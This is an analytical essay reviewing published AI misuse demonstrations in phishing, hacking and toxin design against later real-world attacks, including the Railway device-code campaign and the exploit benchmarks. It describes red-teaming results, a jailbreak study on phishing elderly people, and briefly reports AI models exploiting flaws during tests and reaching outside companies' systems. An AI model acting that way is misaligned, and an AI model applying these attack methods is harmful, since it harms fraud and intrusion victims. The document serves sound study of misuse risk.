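# AI misuse demonstrations that were discounted, and the real-world misuse that did or did not follow

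## What is a discounted misuse demonstration, and how can its record be scored?

A laboratory demonstration of AI misuse is a published test or proof of concept showing that an AI system can do, or help with, something harmful, with no real victim. Since 2019 researchers have published demonstrations of phishing, hacking, propaganda and the design of toxins and pathogens. Other experts have often replied that the results are poor evidence of danger outside the laboratory, and some of those doubts have proved much better founded than others. Chris Bassil's *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* (Asimov Press) describes an experiment, run in 2021 and published in 2022, in which software used by researchers at the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals proposed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules in six hours. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*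 (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could break into software through flaws that were already public.

Critics doubted both results within weeks. There is still no public record of an attack with a molecule designed that way. Hackers, on the other hand, took to AI. The compilers of *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, found AI running at least part of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases they dated to 2024, 13 of the 80 in 2025, and 79 of the 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. (They count published reports, so some of that growth may be growth in attention.)

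### Terms

Discounting a demonstration means giving it little weight as evidence of real danger, for stated reasons. A demonstration's real-world counterpart is a documented case of a person or group using AI for the same task.

The counterpart must be someone's deliberate act. The OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, reports that AI models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI exploited security flaws during cybersecurity tests in 2026, and that some of that activity reached other companies' systems. These were accidents with outside victims but no attacker, so they are neither laboratory demonstrations nor counterparts. Counterparts also differ from "AI incidents", which the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines by their consequences, such as injury,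 disrupted infrastructure or lost property. An accident can meet that definition, while a hacker's failed attack using AI may not, even though it counts as a counterpart.

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools already available. Researchers can measure it in a controlled trial by comparing what one group achieves with access to a model and what another achieves without it. Some AI companies use uplift in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of those policies, quotes one company that set its danger threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The reviewers objected that the company never defined how much uplift was material.

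An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw in software to gain access or control. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is publicly known but not yet patched on every system, so an attacker can start from a published description. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw the vendor does not know about when an attacker first exploits it, so someone had to find it. Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of its test flaws when it had the public description and 7% when it did not.

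### Five grounds for doubt

Critics have given many reasons for discounting demonstrations, and most of them come down to five.

The most obvious reason to discount a demonstration is that the test conditions were artificial. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Gary Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* (2026) that the model had a "much easier job than in real life", because the testers had turned off sandboxing, a defence that makes it hard for an intruder who takes over one program to reach the rest of the machine.

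The security specialist Chris Rohlf made a better-documented version of the complaint in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), which reviewed an earlier paper from the group that later tested one-day flaws. The group's best agent had succeeded on 11 of 15 flaws in websites that the researchers ran in isolation. They then tested it on about 50 live sites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained, and it found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since nobody knows how many of the 50 sites had a flaw to find. Still, the drop is steep, and a test on live targets supports this objection much better than a general remark that laboratories differ from the real world.

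Critics raised a different objection to the molecule software, that it had done only the first of many steps. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), the computational scientist Chris von Csefalvay accepted that such software could propose toxic compounds. But he argued that no model could reliably judge whether anyone could make a given compound at reasonable cost, and that a usable weapon has to meet practical requirements that a toxicity prediction leaves out. Bassil made the same point about medicine, arguing that raw materials, manufacturing and regulation all stand between a promising molecule and a product, which is partly why AI alone had not yet delivered miracle drugs.

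The strength of this objection depends on which step was the hardest. Anthropic noted in a 2026 post that a real campaign against one-day flaws also requires the attacker to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit had historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise, and the company found that frontier models had largely removed that obstacle. According to von Csefalvay, a shortage of new formulas was never the obstacle for nerve agents, because the old agents are lethal enough.

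A demonstration may also be discounted because nobody seems to want to do what it shows. Von Csefalvay saw "no burning desire anywhere in the world right now" for a new nerve agent of this kind. An economic form of this argument is older than chatbots. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked why most internet users go unharmed each year when so many attacks are possible. They answered that an attacker who works at scale needs to profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth.

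Evidence from criminals gives this some support. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that low-skilled offenders got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already met their needs. AI mattered more in bot farming and some romance scams, where much of the work was already automated. The economic argument is therefore the less secure of the two, because it depends on costs. If AI makes the labour cheap enough, an attack that was unprofitable in 2011 may be profitable now.

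Some critics focus instead on who is giving the warning. Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), called the Mythos announcement "very much a PR play". Hughes and colleagues use "criti-hype" for alarm that makes a technology seem more powerful than it is. They argue that such alarm attracts investors and favours regulation that only large companies can meet. In November 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated away, as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

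A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a result, but it does not tell anyone what the check will find. Schneier, in the same post, accepted that the new models really were better at attacking software. He also reported that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's vulnerability findings with older, cheaper, public models. This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the findings. It also invites another objection, that Mythos had added less than the announcement implied. (Schneier's own reading was narrower, since finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack.)

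The remaining ground for discounting a demonstration is that it shows no gain over existing tools, and Rohlf pressed it hardest. The website-hacking researchers did not compare their agent with sqlmap or Burp, security tools that already find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by brute force. Without that comparison, Rohlf argued, nobody could judge whether the agent gave an attacker any advantage. In a second post about the one-day study, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) warned against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI".

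### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that complaint into a method. The paper examines open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot see how people use them. It defines marginal risk as how much these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already allow.

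Their assessment has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. List the defences already in place.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk on top of all that.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A spam filter, for example, may stop a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds no information. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method in outline to two threats and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open models had made it much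 easier for non-experts to produce images of specific people, and there were already victims.

Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They meant that these studies did not show an increased risk on their own, not that they were flawed. This standard puts the burden of proof on whoever gives the warning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The companies acted on an inconclusive result, which by Kapoor and colleagues' standard leaves the marginal risk unproven.

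The comparison seems clearly right in principle, since a tool that duplicates a search engine is not a new danger. But the result depends on the baseline and the date. If a closed model already helps attackers, an open model of the same quality may add little risk, even though AI as a whole has added a lot. The paper's low rating for flaw-finding also rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The rating therefore describes marginal risk in February 2024 and may not hold later.

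### The outcome scale

A case can be scored on a five-level scale by how far real attackers have gone in using AI for the task the researchers demonstrated.

1. No observed attempt. An example is the AI-designed nerve agent as of April 2022, when von Csefalvay could see nobody who wanted one.
2. Attempt or interest. In April 2024 someone tried to deceive the password-manager company LastPass with an imitation of its chief executive's voice, a case listed in *AI Hacking Incidents*.
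3. AI assisted people. The same database has the hacking group Charcoal Typhoon using ChatGPT in early 2024 as a helper, with humans running the operation.
4. AI carried out steps itself. A hacker set the Chinese model DeepSeek to attack systems autonomously, as described in the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), and those attacks failed.
5. Documented harm. In a spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, AI did 80–90% of the tactical hacking work and the attackers breached real organisations, according to the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025).

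Harm counts even when AI assists people rather than acting on its own. The fraudsters who used a deepfake video call to rob the engineering firm Arup in 2024 belong at the top of the scale. But the harm must come through the AI's part in the attack. The DeepSeek user also broke into systems by conventional means and stole data, and those thefts do not raise the score.

How certain it is that attackers used AI is a separate question from how severe the incident was. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades 146 of its 289 cases as confirmed, meaning that a model provider, victim, government or primary investigator stated, with evidence, that the attackers used AI. In another 110, a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. In the remaining 33, AI use is only suspected.

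A case qualifies for scoring only if it has a demonstration that anyone can cite and a published doubt about that demonstration. LeCun's charge does not qualify by itself, because he was attacking a company's account of a real intrusion, not a laboratory test. General scepticism about AI does not qualify either. Because the rule leaves out demonstrations that nobody disputed in print, the qualifying cases cannot show how often warnings in general come true.

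### Three questions that critics and defenders confuse

If a critic doubts a demonstration and attackers later use AI for the same task, the critic was not necessarily wrong. There are three separate questions: whether the result was true of the model tested, whether attackers later did the same thing, and whether AI made the harm worse.

Von Csefalvay answered yes to the question about the model and doubted only that real-world consequences would follow. Rohlf, by contrast, questioned what the model had done in the one-day study. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws, so GPT-4 may have been assembling other people's work when the researchers thought it was hacking on its own. Attackers' use of stronger models in 2026 can't settle what GPT-4 was doing in 2024. Rohlf had also limited the verdict to the models of the day, so later misuse counts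 only against people who took it as a forecast.

In the DeepSeek case, AI was used without adding to the harm. A real attacker handed the work to an AI, but the damage came from attacks the same person carried out by hand. The added harm is harder to judge in the Claude campaign, where the breaches were real and AI did most of the tactical work, because we would need an estimate of what the same hackers could have done without Claude.

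## Did AI-written phishing become a real crime tool?

Phishing uses deceptive messages to obtain access, data or money, and spear phishing tailors them to one person. Researchers were testing language models on phishing within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and criminals have since started using them. Nobody has shown that AI-written emails fool more people than those written by a skilled human, but the evidence that AI makes tailored messages cheap to produce is much stronger.

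### The experiments

In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a separate message for each of more than 600 British members of parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages. Each email written with GPT-3.5 cost less than a cent. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours.

Hazell argued that if tailored messages are that cheap, attackers can afford to send them to ordinary people, not only to the rich and powerful. That would weaken Florêncio and Herley's economic objection. But Hazell conceded that parts of the messages were contrived, and did not test them on anyone, so the study does not show whether people would click.

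Later in 2023, IBM compared a phishing email written by ChatGPT with one by its own team, which writes such emails to test companies' defences, in a trial on more than 800 employees of a healthcare company. ChatGPT's email took five minutes to produce, while the team's emails usually took about 16 hours. The team's email did slightly better, with a click rate of 14% against 11%, according to SecurityWeek. Two other organisations withdrew from the trial after reading both emails because they expected too many of their staff to click.

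A three-point gap in a trial that size could be due to chance. The trial also didn't test writing alone, because IBM's team had researched the company and built its email around a real wellness programme for staff, while ChatGPT worked from general concerns in the healthcare industry. The human-written email may have done better because of that research rather than the quality of its writing.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, let the AI do the homework as well. (Bruce Schneier, later so sceptical of the Mythos announcement, was one of the authors.) Their tool searched the web for each target, compiled a profile and wrote an email from it. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing, and assigned them at random to four groups. The share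 who clicked was:

- 12% for an ordinary spam email
- 54% for an email by human experts
- 54% for emails the AI produced alone
- 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending

Each group had about 25 people, so 12% is three people and 54% is thirteen or fourteen. The gap between the AI emails and the spam is too large to be explained by chance. The tie between AI and experts is much less certain, because with so few people the AI's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a larger study that better supports a tie. Among 9,000 people at a university, AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation did as well as those written by communications professionals.

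For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists and sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. They sent no human-written emails for comparison. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, which took them to an explanation of the study. The paper calls these people "compromised", but all they did was open the link.

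The Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), reported that 11% alongside a figure from the security firm Proofpoint, whose clients had sent their own employees millions of simulated scam emails, 5.8% of which fooled the recipient. Proofpoint's figure is a rate per email, while the 11% is a share of volunteers, who received up to three emails each. The AI's rate per email was 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's. This doesn't show that the AI emails were worse, since retired volunteers and office workers are different audiences, and Heiding and Lermen suspected that receiving several odd emails within a few days had put people on their guard. The reporters had also picked the nine emails that looked likeliest to work from several dozen they generated, which may have raised the AI's rate.

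Researchers can't ethically go much further than this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) did not send anything to its targets, citing the ethics of a direct test. Instead, one group of participants rated AI-written emails and another rated real phishing emails. None of these experiments measured how often a click turns into money, which is what a criminal cares about.

### Where "fifty times" comes from

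Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The figure comes from a model that used no financial records from criminals. The model multiplies the chance that an email gets a click, the chance that a click leads to a payment, and the average payment to get the expected income per email. They took the click rates from their experiment and an average payment of $136 from industry estimates. They had no credible data on how many phishing clicks lead to a payment, so they used the median rate from legitimate marketing, 2.35%. They then subtracted the sending costs and the wage the phisher could have earned elsewhere.

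With the median rate and a Russian wage, the sums look like this:

| | Human expert | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Expected income per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Profit per hour | −$2.00 | $94.80 |

An email earns practically the same whether AI or an expert writes it, so AI's whole advantage is that it takes less time. At the highest marketing rate, 7.9%, the model estimate is about $339 an hour for AI and $6 for the expert.

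But the model is based on the expert spending half an hour on each recipient, while in the experiment the expert email was one text sent to the whole group. Half an hour spread over 25 people is little more than a minute each. By the same arithmetic, the expert would make about $81 an hour, not far behind the AI. Heiding and colleagues reply that one text would not suit a larger and more varied audience, which seems right. Still, the fifty-fold figure combines the click rate of a shared email with the labour cost of individual ones.

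The model also fails to account for ordinary phishing. It assumes that each spam email takes 15 minutes of work, which would mean that a spammer always earns more in a normal job. Criminals send billions of phishing messages a day, so they have evidently found a cheaper method.

A more useful estimate is the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at about $16,000 in labour. An attacker would recover that after roughly 10,000 targets at the median rate. The cost is a real obstacle for a lone criminal, but a much smaller one for somebody who can rent a finished tool.

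### Reasons to discount the results

Mass phishing, which sends the same text to everybody, was already cheap and effective without AI. Spear phishing took much more work per target. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write to one person by hand. Some spear phishing had been automated before chatbots, though. Hazell describes SNAP_R, which wrote phishing tweets six times as fast as a person, with a similar click rate. Building it took considerable expertise, most of which newer models made unnecessary.

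Another objection is that human writers did as well as the AI. The experiments support this, but it is a weak reason for calm because few criminals write as well as IBM's professionals. A fraudster who doesn't speak the victim's language gains a lot from AI that only matches an expert. None of these studies measured that gain, known as uplift, because they compared AI with experts or with old spam.

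Kapoor and colleagues argue that spam filters may stop an email whether a person or an AI wrote it, and Heiding and colleagues' own results give this some support. The sender's address made their participants suspicious more often than anything in the text did. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge a set of emails, it flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones, of which there were only 18.

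Their trouble with the control email suggests the opposite. Email programs kept blocking the recycled spam, often because people had already reported its text or links, and the researchers had to revise it until it got through. Filters that recognise known messages are weaker when every message is new, and a language model can easily write a new one each time.

### How attackers took it up

OpenAI wrote in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model was useful for drafting phishing emails. When IBM published its comparison, its security researchers had not seen criminals using generative AI for phishing on a wide scale, though they had found tools such as WormGPT being advertised for phishing and sold on forums.

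The first detailed disclosure came in February 2024, nine months after Hazell's paper. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that OpenAI, working with Microsoft, had closed the accounts of five hacking groups tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. One of them, Charcoal Typhoon, had produced content that OpenAI thought was probably meant for phishing. OpenAI said its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks. SecureWorld (2024) also described the gain over existing non-AI tools as limited.

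OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low estimate, but its disclosure identified no victims and contained nothing that contradicted the estimate. The disclosure showed that capable attackers wanted the help, but not whether it made them more successful. Much the same is true of Google's January 2025 report that APT42, an Iranian state-backed hacking group, had used the company's Gemini model to prepare phishing campaigns.

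Reuters interviewed three people whom criminals had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, and all three said they had routinely used ChatGPT there. They used it to translate, play roles and write believable answers to victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, called it "the most-used AI tool to help scammers do their thing". This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that AI mattered more in romance scams than in amateur hacking. It also suggests that AI may be more important for keeping up weeks of plausible conversation than for writing the single emails that most of the experiments tested.

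In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot that used Claude, among other models, to help people run romance scams. The company also told Reuters that it had caught and banned scammers who were using Claude for phishing. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said criminals were increasingly using AI at every stage of a fraud.

Investigators who arrive after an attack have a harder time detecting AI use, because they can rarely tell from a finished email who or what wrote it. Cisco Talos, which responds to break-ins at other organisations, did not document a specific AI tool in a phishing campaign until early 2026. The tool was Softr, a service for building web applications.

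### The Railway campaign

In the largest documented case, which began in February 2026, attackers ran a phishing operation from Railway, a commercial cloud-hosting service, and got into the Microsoft accounts of hundreds of businesses. In CyberScoop's *An AI-powered phishing campaign has compromised hundreds of organizations*, a manager at Huntress, the security company that discovered the operation, said the culprit seemed to be a smaller actor with about a dozen internet addresses. Fixed Intel's *Device Code Phishing Hits 340+ Microsoft 365 Orgs Across Five Countries*, a summary of news coverage, lists victims in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany.

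The attackers used device-code phishing. Microsoft lets people sign in on some devices by typing a short code into a web page. In this attack, the victim types the attacker's code into Microsoft's real page, which lets the attacker into the victim's account without the password.

Huntress and Microsoft connect the surge in such attacks with EvilTokens, a phishing kit that criminals can rent. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* describes a kit with built-in AI and reports that one wave hit 344 organisations with no two lures identical. Hazell had warned of something close to this, a different message for every target at almost no cost. Renting also removes the obstacle in Heiding and colleagues' estimate, because subscribers don't have to build anything. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) notes that criminals were making these gains even though they generally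 lack the money and computing power for the most advanced AI.

Better text filters would have been only a partial defence. When a second wave came from a different hosting company, Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* advised defenders to look for clusters of successful sign-ins from unusual hosting providers. That advice works equally well against lures written by people, so those who said it makes little difference to defence whether AI wrote the lure were partly right, even about a campaign that succeeded.

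### The Arup video call

The best-known theft by AI impersonation relied on video rather than writing. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, the engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues, and transferred about $25 million.

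The Arup employee was suspicious of the written message but was convinced by the faces on the video call. The case is therefore strong evidence that AI impersonation can cause large losses, but weak evidence about AI-written email.

### More messages, or better ones?

The most quoted figure for the success of AI phishing appears in the *Digital Defense Report 2025*, where Microsoft (2025) wrote that AI-automated emails "achieved 54% click-through rates compared to 12% for standard attempts". Microsoft gives no source in that sentence, but the numbers almost certainly came from Heiding and colleagues' experiment rather than from the five billion emails Microsoft screens each day. Both percentages match the experiment exactly, and Microsoft cites the study two sentences later for the claim about fifty-fold profits.

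The press then reported the numbers as a general fact. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* reported that AI emails were 4.5 times more likely to fool people. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* compared them with human attempts in its headline. But in the experiment, human experts did exactly as well as the AI. The 4.5 figure came from comparing the AI emails with the 12% rate for one recycled spam message, tested on about 25 people.

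Field data are much less dramatic. Phishing was the entry point in 8% of the break-ins Microsoft's incident responders handled in the year to June 2024, and in 6% the following year. A separate category, social engineering, rose from 8% to 10%. Cisco Talos, which has different clients, found that phishing was the most common entry point in early 2026. None of these figures measures how often phishing succeeds, and phishing could have increased overall even as its share of break-ins fell.

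Some of the reported growth has little to do with AI. According to Heiding and colleagues, phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT. Microsoft suggested that a 32% rise in attacks on people's accounts in the first half of 2025 might reflect AI-written lures, but it also reported that more than 97% of such attacks were attempts to guess passwords, which need no lure.

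Huntress found that device-code phishing rose by 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. The kits probably caused some of this increase, but the technique was already spreading before EvilTokens appeared. Microsoft had reported that 93% of the device-code attacks it saw in the year to June 2025 came in the last six months of that period.

The one claim of better results from the field comes from Microsoft, whose analysis of a device-code campaign that used Railway reported "a higher success rate" than in earlier attacks of this type. Microsoft credited this to automation, particularly software that got around the short lifetime of the sign-in codes, not to more persuasive writing.

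Measuring whether AI-written phishing messages work better than human-written ones requires knowing how many messages criminals sent, which of them AI wrote, and how many of each kind succeeded. Defenders mostly see the messages they block and the victims who report. The Canadian bank BMO told Reuters that it blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees each month. The head of its cyberfraud unit was convinced that criminals were using AI to work faster and with more sophistication, which may well be true, but nobody can tell from a count of blocked emails.

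### Score

AI-written phishing reached the third level of the outcome scale, "AI assisted people", by February 2024. The Railway campaign raises it to the top level, "documented harm", because the attackers used AI-generated lures to help them break into hundreds of real organisations. Someone who thinks the sign-in trick alone explains the break-ins could reasonably choose the fourth level, "AI carried out steps itself". For fraud in general, that lower score is hard to defend given the scam compounds, even though Reuters did not trace a particular loss to a particular ChatGPT reply.

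Though this is a matter of judgement, AI probably made phishing more harmful, mainly by letting small operators send tailored messages to far more people. The doubters were right that AI wrote no better than a good human, but that was a poor reason to expect criminals not to use it.

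## Did attackers come to exploit software flaws with AI?

They did, but it took about two years. In early 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that GPT-4 could break into websites and other software on its own. Chris Rohlf disputed both of their papers and was mostly right about the models of that time. By November 2026, Google was describing attackers whose software, without human direction, identified flaws from vendors' security patches and then used them to attack websites.

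### The website experiment

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, gave a GPT-4 agent a web browser, a command line and six public documents about web hacking. They told it to hack test websites with 15 known flaws, without naming the flaws. The agent got five attempts of up to ten minutes at each flaw and exploited 11 of the 15 at least once. A single attempt succeeded 43% of the time.

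Counting this way is reasonable because an attacker needs to get in only once. Rohlf pointed out that a public website often receives tens of thousands of similar requests within minutes, so the failed attempts might not stand out.

The GPT-4 agent exploited all four flaws that the researchers rated easy, five of the six medium ones and two of the five hard ones. GPT-3.5 exploited one, and eight open-weight models exploited none. GPT-4's success rate fell to 13% when the researchers removed the documents and detailed instructions, so the result depended a good deal on people who knew how to set up the agent.

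Rohlf thought the flaws were too familiar to prove much. Security testers had been automating even the harder database attacks for more than 15 years, and one of the 15 tasks was guessing passwords, which takes no intelligence with a good list. Based on the number of steps the agent took, Rohlf expected ordinary tools to need about as many, or slightly more. The paper's results support Rohlf's complaint about difficulty, since the agent did well on textbook flaws and badly on hard ones.

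Rohlf also objected to what the researchers withheld. They published neither their instructions to the agent nor the documents it used, and they gave few details of the test websites. A passage about the agent reading "source code" made Rohlf suspect that it could see the sites' inner workings, which an outside attacker usually can't, though the passage may only have meant the code that every browser receives. Fang and colleagues had already said that security researchers commonly describe a method without releasing the steps, and they offered the details to other researchers on request. Rohlf argued that because these attacks were old, secrecy protected nobody and stopped defenders from checking the claim. He seems right about the test websites, at least, since a description of how they were built would have helped readers judge the result and given very little help to a criminal.

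The paper's cost estimate is more favorable to the agent than its own field test supports. It puts the cost of a successful hack at $9.81, against about $80 for a human analyst, but assumes the 43% success rate that the agent achieved on websites that all had a flaw. In the field test, the agent found one flaw across about 50 live sites. At roughly $4.19 a run, a single pass over those sites costs about $210. An attacker working at scale also pays for the sites where the agent finds nothing, and Florêncio and Herley thought this cost kept most people safe.

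Both sides overstated what that flaw showed. Rohlf wrote that the flaw was not exploitable, but the researchers reported only that the site held no personal information and that they therefore found no concrete harm. Yet in the paper's conclusion they called their results "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models", which contradicts their own account of the live test.

### The one-day study

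Two months later, the same group moved from websites it had built to flaws in real software. Fang and colleagues collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities, 14 of them from the CVE database, a public list of known flaws with brief descriptions. Eight of the 15 were rated "high" or "critical" severity. The researchers reproduced each flaw on isolated machines and gave the agent the public description, a browser, a command line and web search.

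GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts, and its individual attempts succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one (7%).

The researchers also ran two open-source security scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, which found nothing. This was only a limited version of the comparison Rohlf had asked for in February. The researchers could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, because the scanners aren't built for those kinds, and they did not test sqlmap or Burp, the tools Rohlf had named.

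Rohlf's reply focused on web search. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long. The official database entry for each of those flaws linked to the exploit, and the entry was often the first result on Google. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions with no way to search, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits supplied.

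The paper offers three pieces of evidence that might answer this, and none of them quite does:

- GPT-4 exploited 9 of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended. This shows that it was not reciting exploits from memory, but it could still have looked them up.
- Its success rate collapsed without the description. That fits the idea that it needed the description to work out an attack. It fits Rohlf's idea equally well, because an agent that doesn't know which flaw it is dealing with doesn't know what to search for.
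- Nine other models failed at the same tasks. If the exploits were a search away, finding and running them must still have been beyond those models, so GPT-4 was contributing something.

Rohlf accepted that last point and called GPT-4 useful for joining up existing pieces of code. The disagreement was about whether to call this hacking. The paper doesn't include the experiment that could have settled it, which was to give the agent the description but no web search. The researchers published no code or output, so readers couldn't check the agent's records either. They withheld the instructions at OpenAI's request.

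On one point, Rohlf rated GPT-4 more highly than the researchers did. They suggested that it had failed on one flaw because the flaw's description was in Chinese. Rohlf pasted the Chinese text into GPT-4, which explained the flaw and the accompanying code in detail.

Whether GPT-4 worked out the exploits or found them online matters less for misuse than it might seem, though, because a program that finds a published exploit, adapts it to a target and runs it would still be useful to a criminal who can't do those things, or who wants to do them a thousand times. Rohlf agreed that models are good at scaling up slow, manual work, but thought this did not change the balance between attackers and defenders. That was a judgement about consequences, and he had no more data to support it than the researchers had for their warnings.

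### Harder tests and newer models

The group's next paper covered flaws that nobody had described to the agent. Schneier shared its summary in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*. In it, the researchers acknowledged that single agents still did badly on such flaws and proposed using teams of agents instead.

The same laboratory then built a test that made its earlier figures look high. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reproduced 40 critical-rated flaws in web applications, each of which took 5 to 24 hours of work. It tested three kinds of agent running on GPT-4o, a newer model than the one in the 2024 studies. Unlike the earlier papers, it came with public code and data, which addressed Rohlf's complaint about secrecy.

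The paper reports its results inconsistently. The summary gives a best score of 13%, while the results section gives 13% without a description of the flaw and 25% with one. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper that collects scores on the test, lists the original results as 10% and 12.5%. All of these scores are far below 87%. The flaws weren't necessarily harder to exploit, since a critical rating partly reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit. The lower scores make it more likely that the 15 flaws in the 2024 study were an unusually easy selection, as Rohlf had argued, though Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

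Their results also bear on Rohlf's other objection. The team of agents that did well on database attacks used sqlmap, and the researchers credit the tool with a significant part of the team's success. In one case, the agents tried to write a database attack themselves, failed 12 times, and went back to sqlmap. So in 2025, AI was often operating existing tools rather than replacing them.

Newer models soon scored much higher. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% in February 2026, apparently on 34 of the 40 flaws. The exact figure may be unreliable, because OpenAI used the original version of the test, and auditors had already found problems with how it measured success. But the agents of 2025 scored only around 10% on that same version, and faulty scoring is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

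In May 2026, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test, with 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software: ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The agent is given a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, usually just crashing the program. It has two hours to write an exploit that runs unauthorized code. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret value it could not otherwise reach.

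| Model | Working exploits (of 898) | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues added a check that addresses Rohlf's complaint about the one-day study. A second AI agent reviews each apparent success and rejects it if the first agent used an easier flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. The check is only as reliable as the reviewing agent, but it is much better than having no record. So by the spring of 2026 the best models really were writing exploits, including for software that specialists find difficult, though nobody can say with confidence that GPT-4 had done so.

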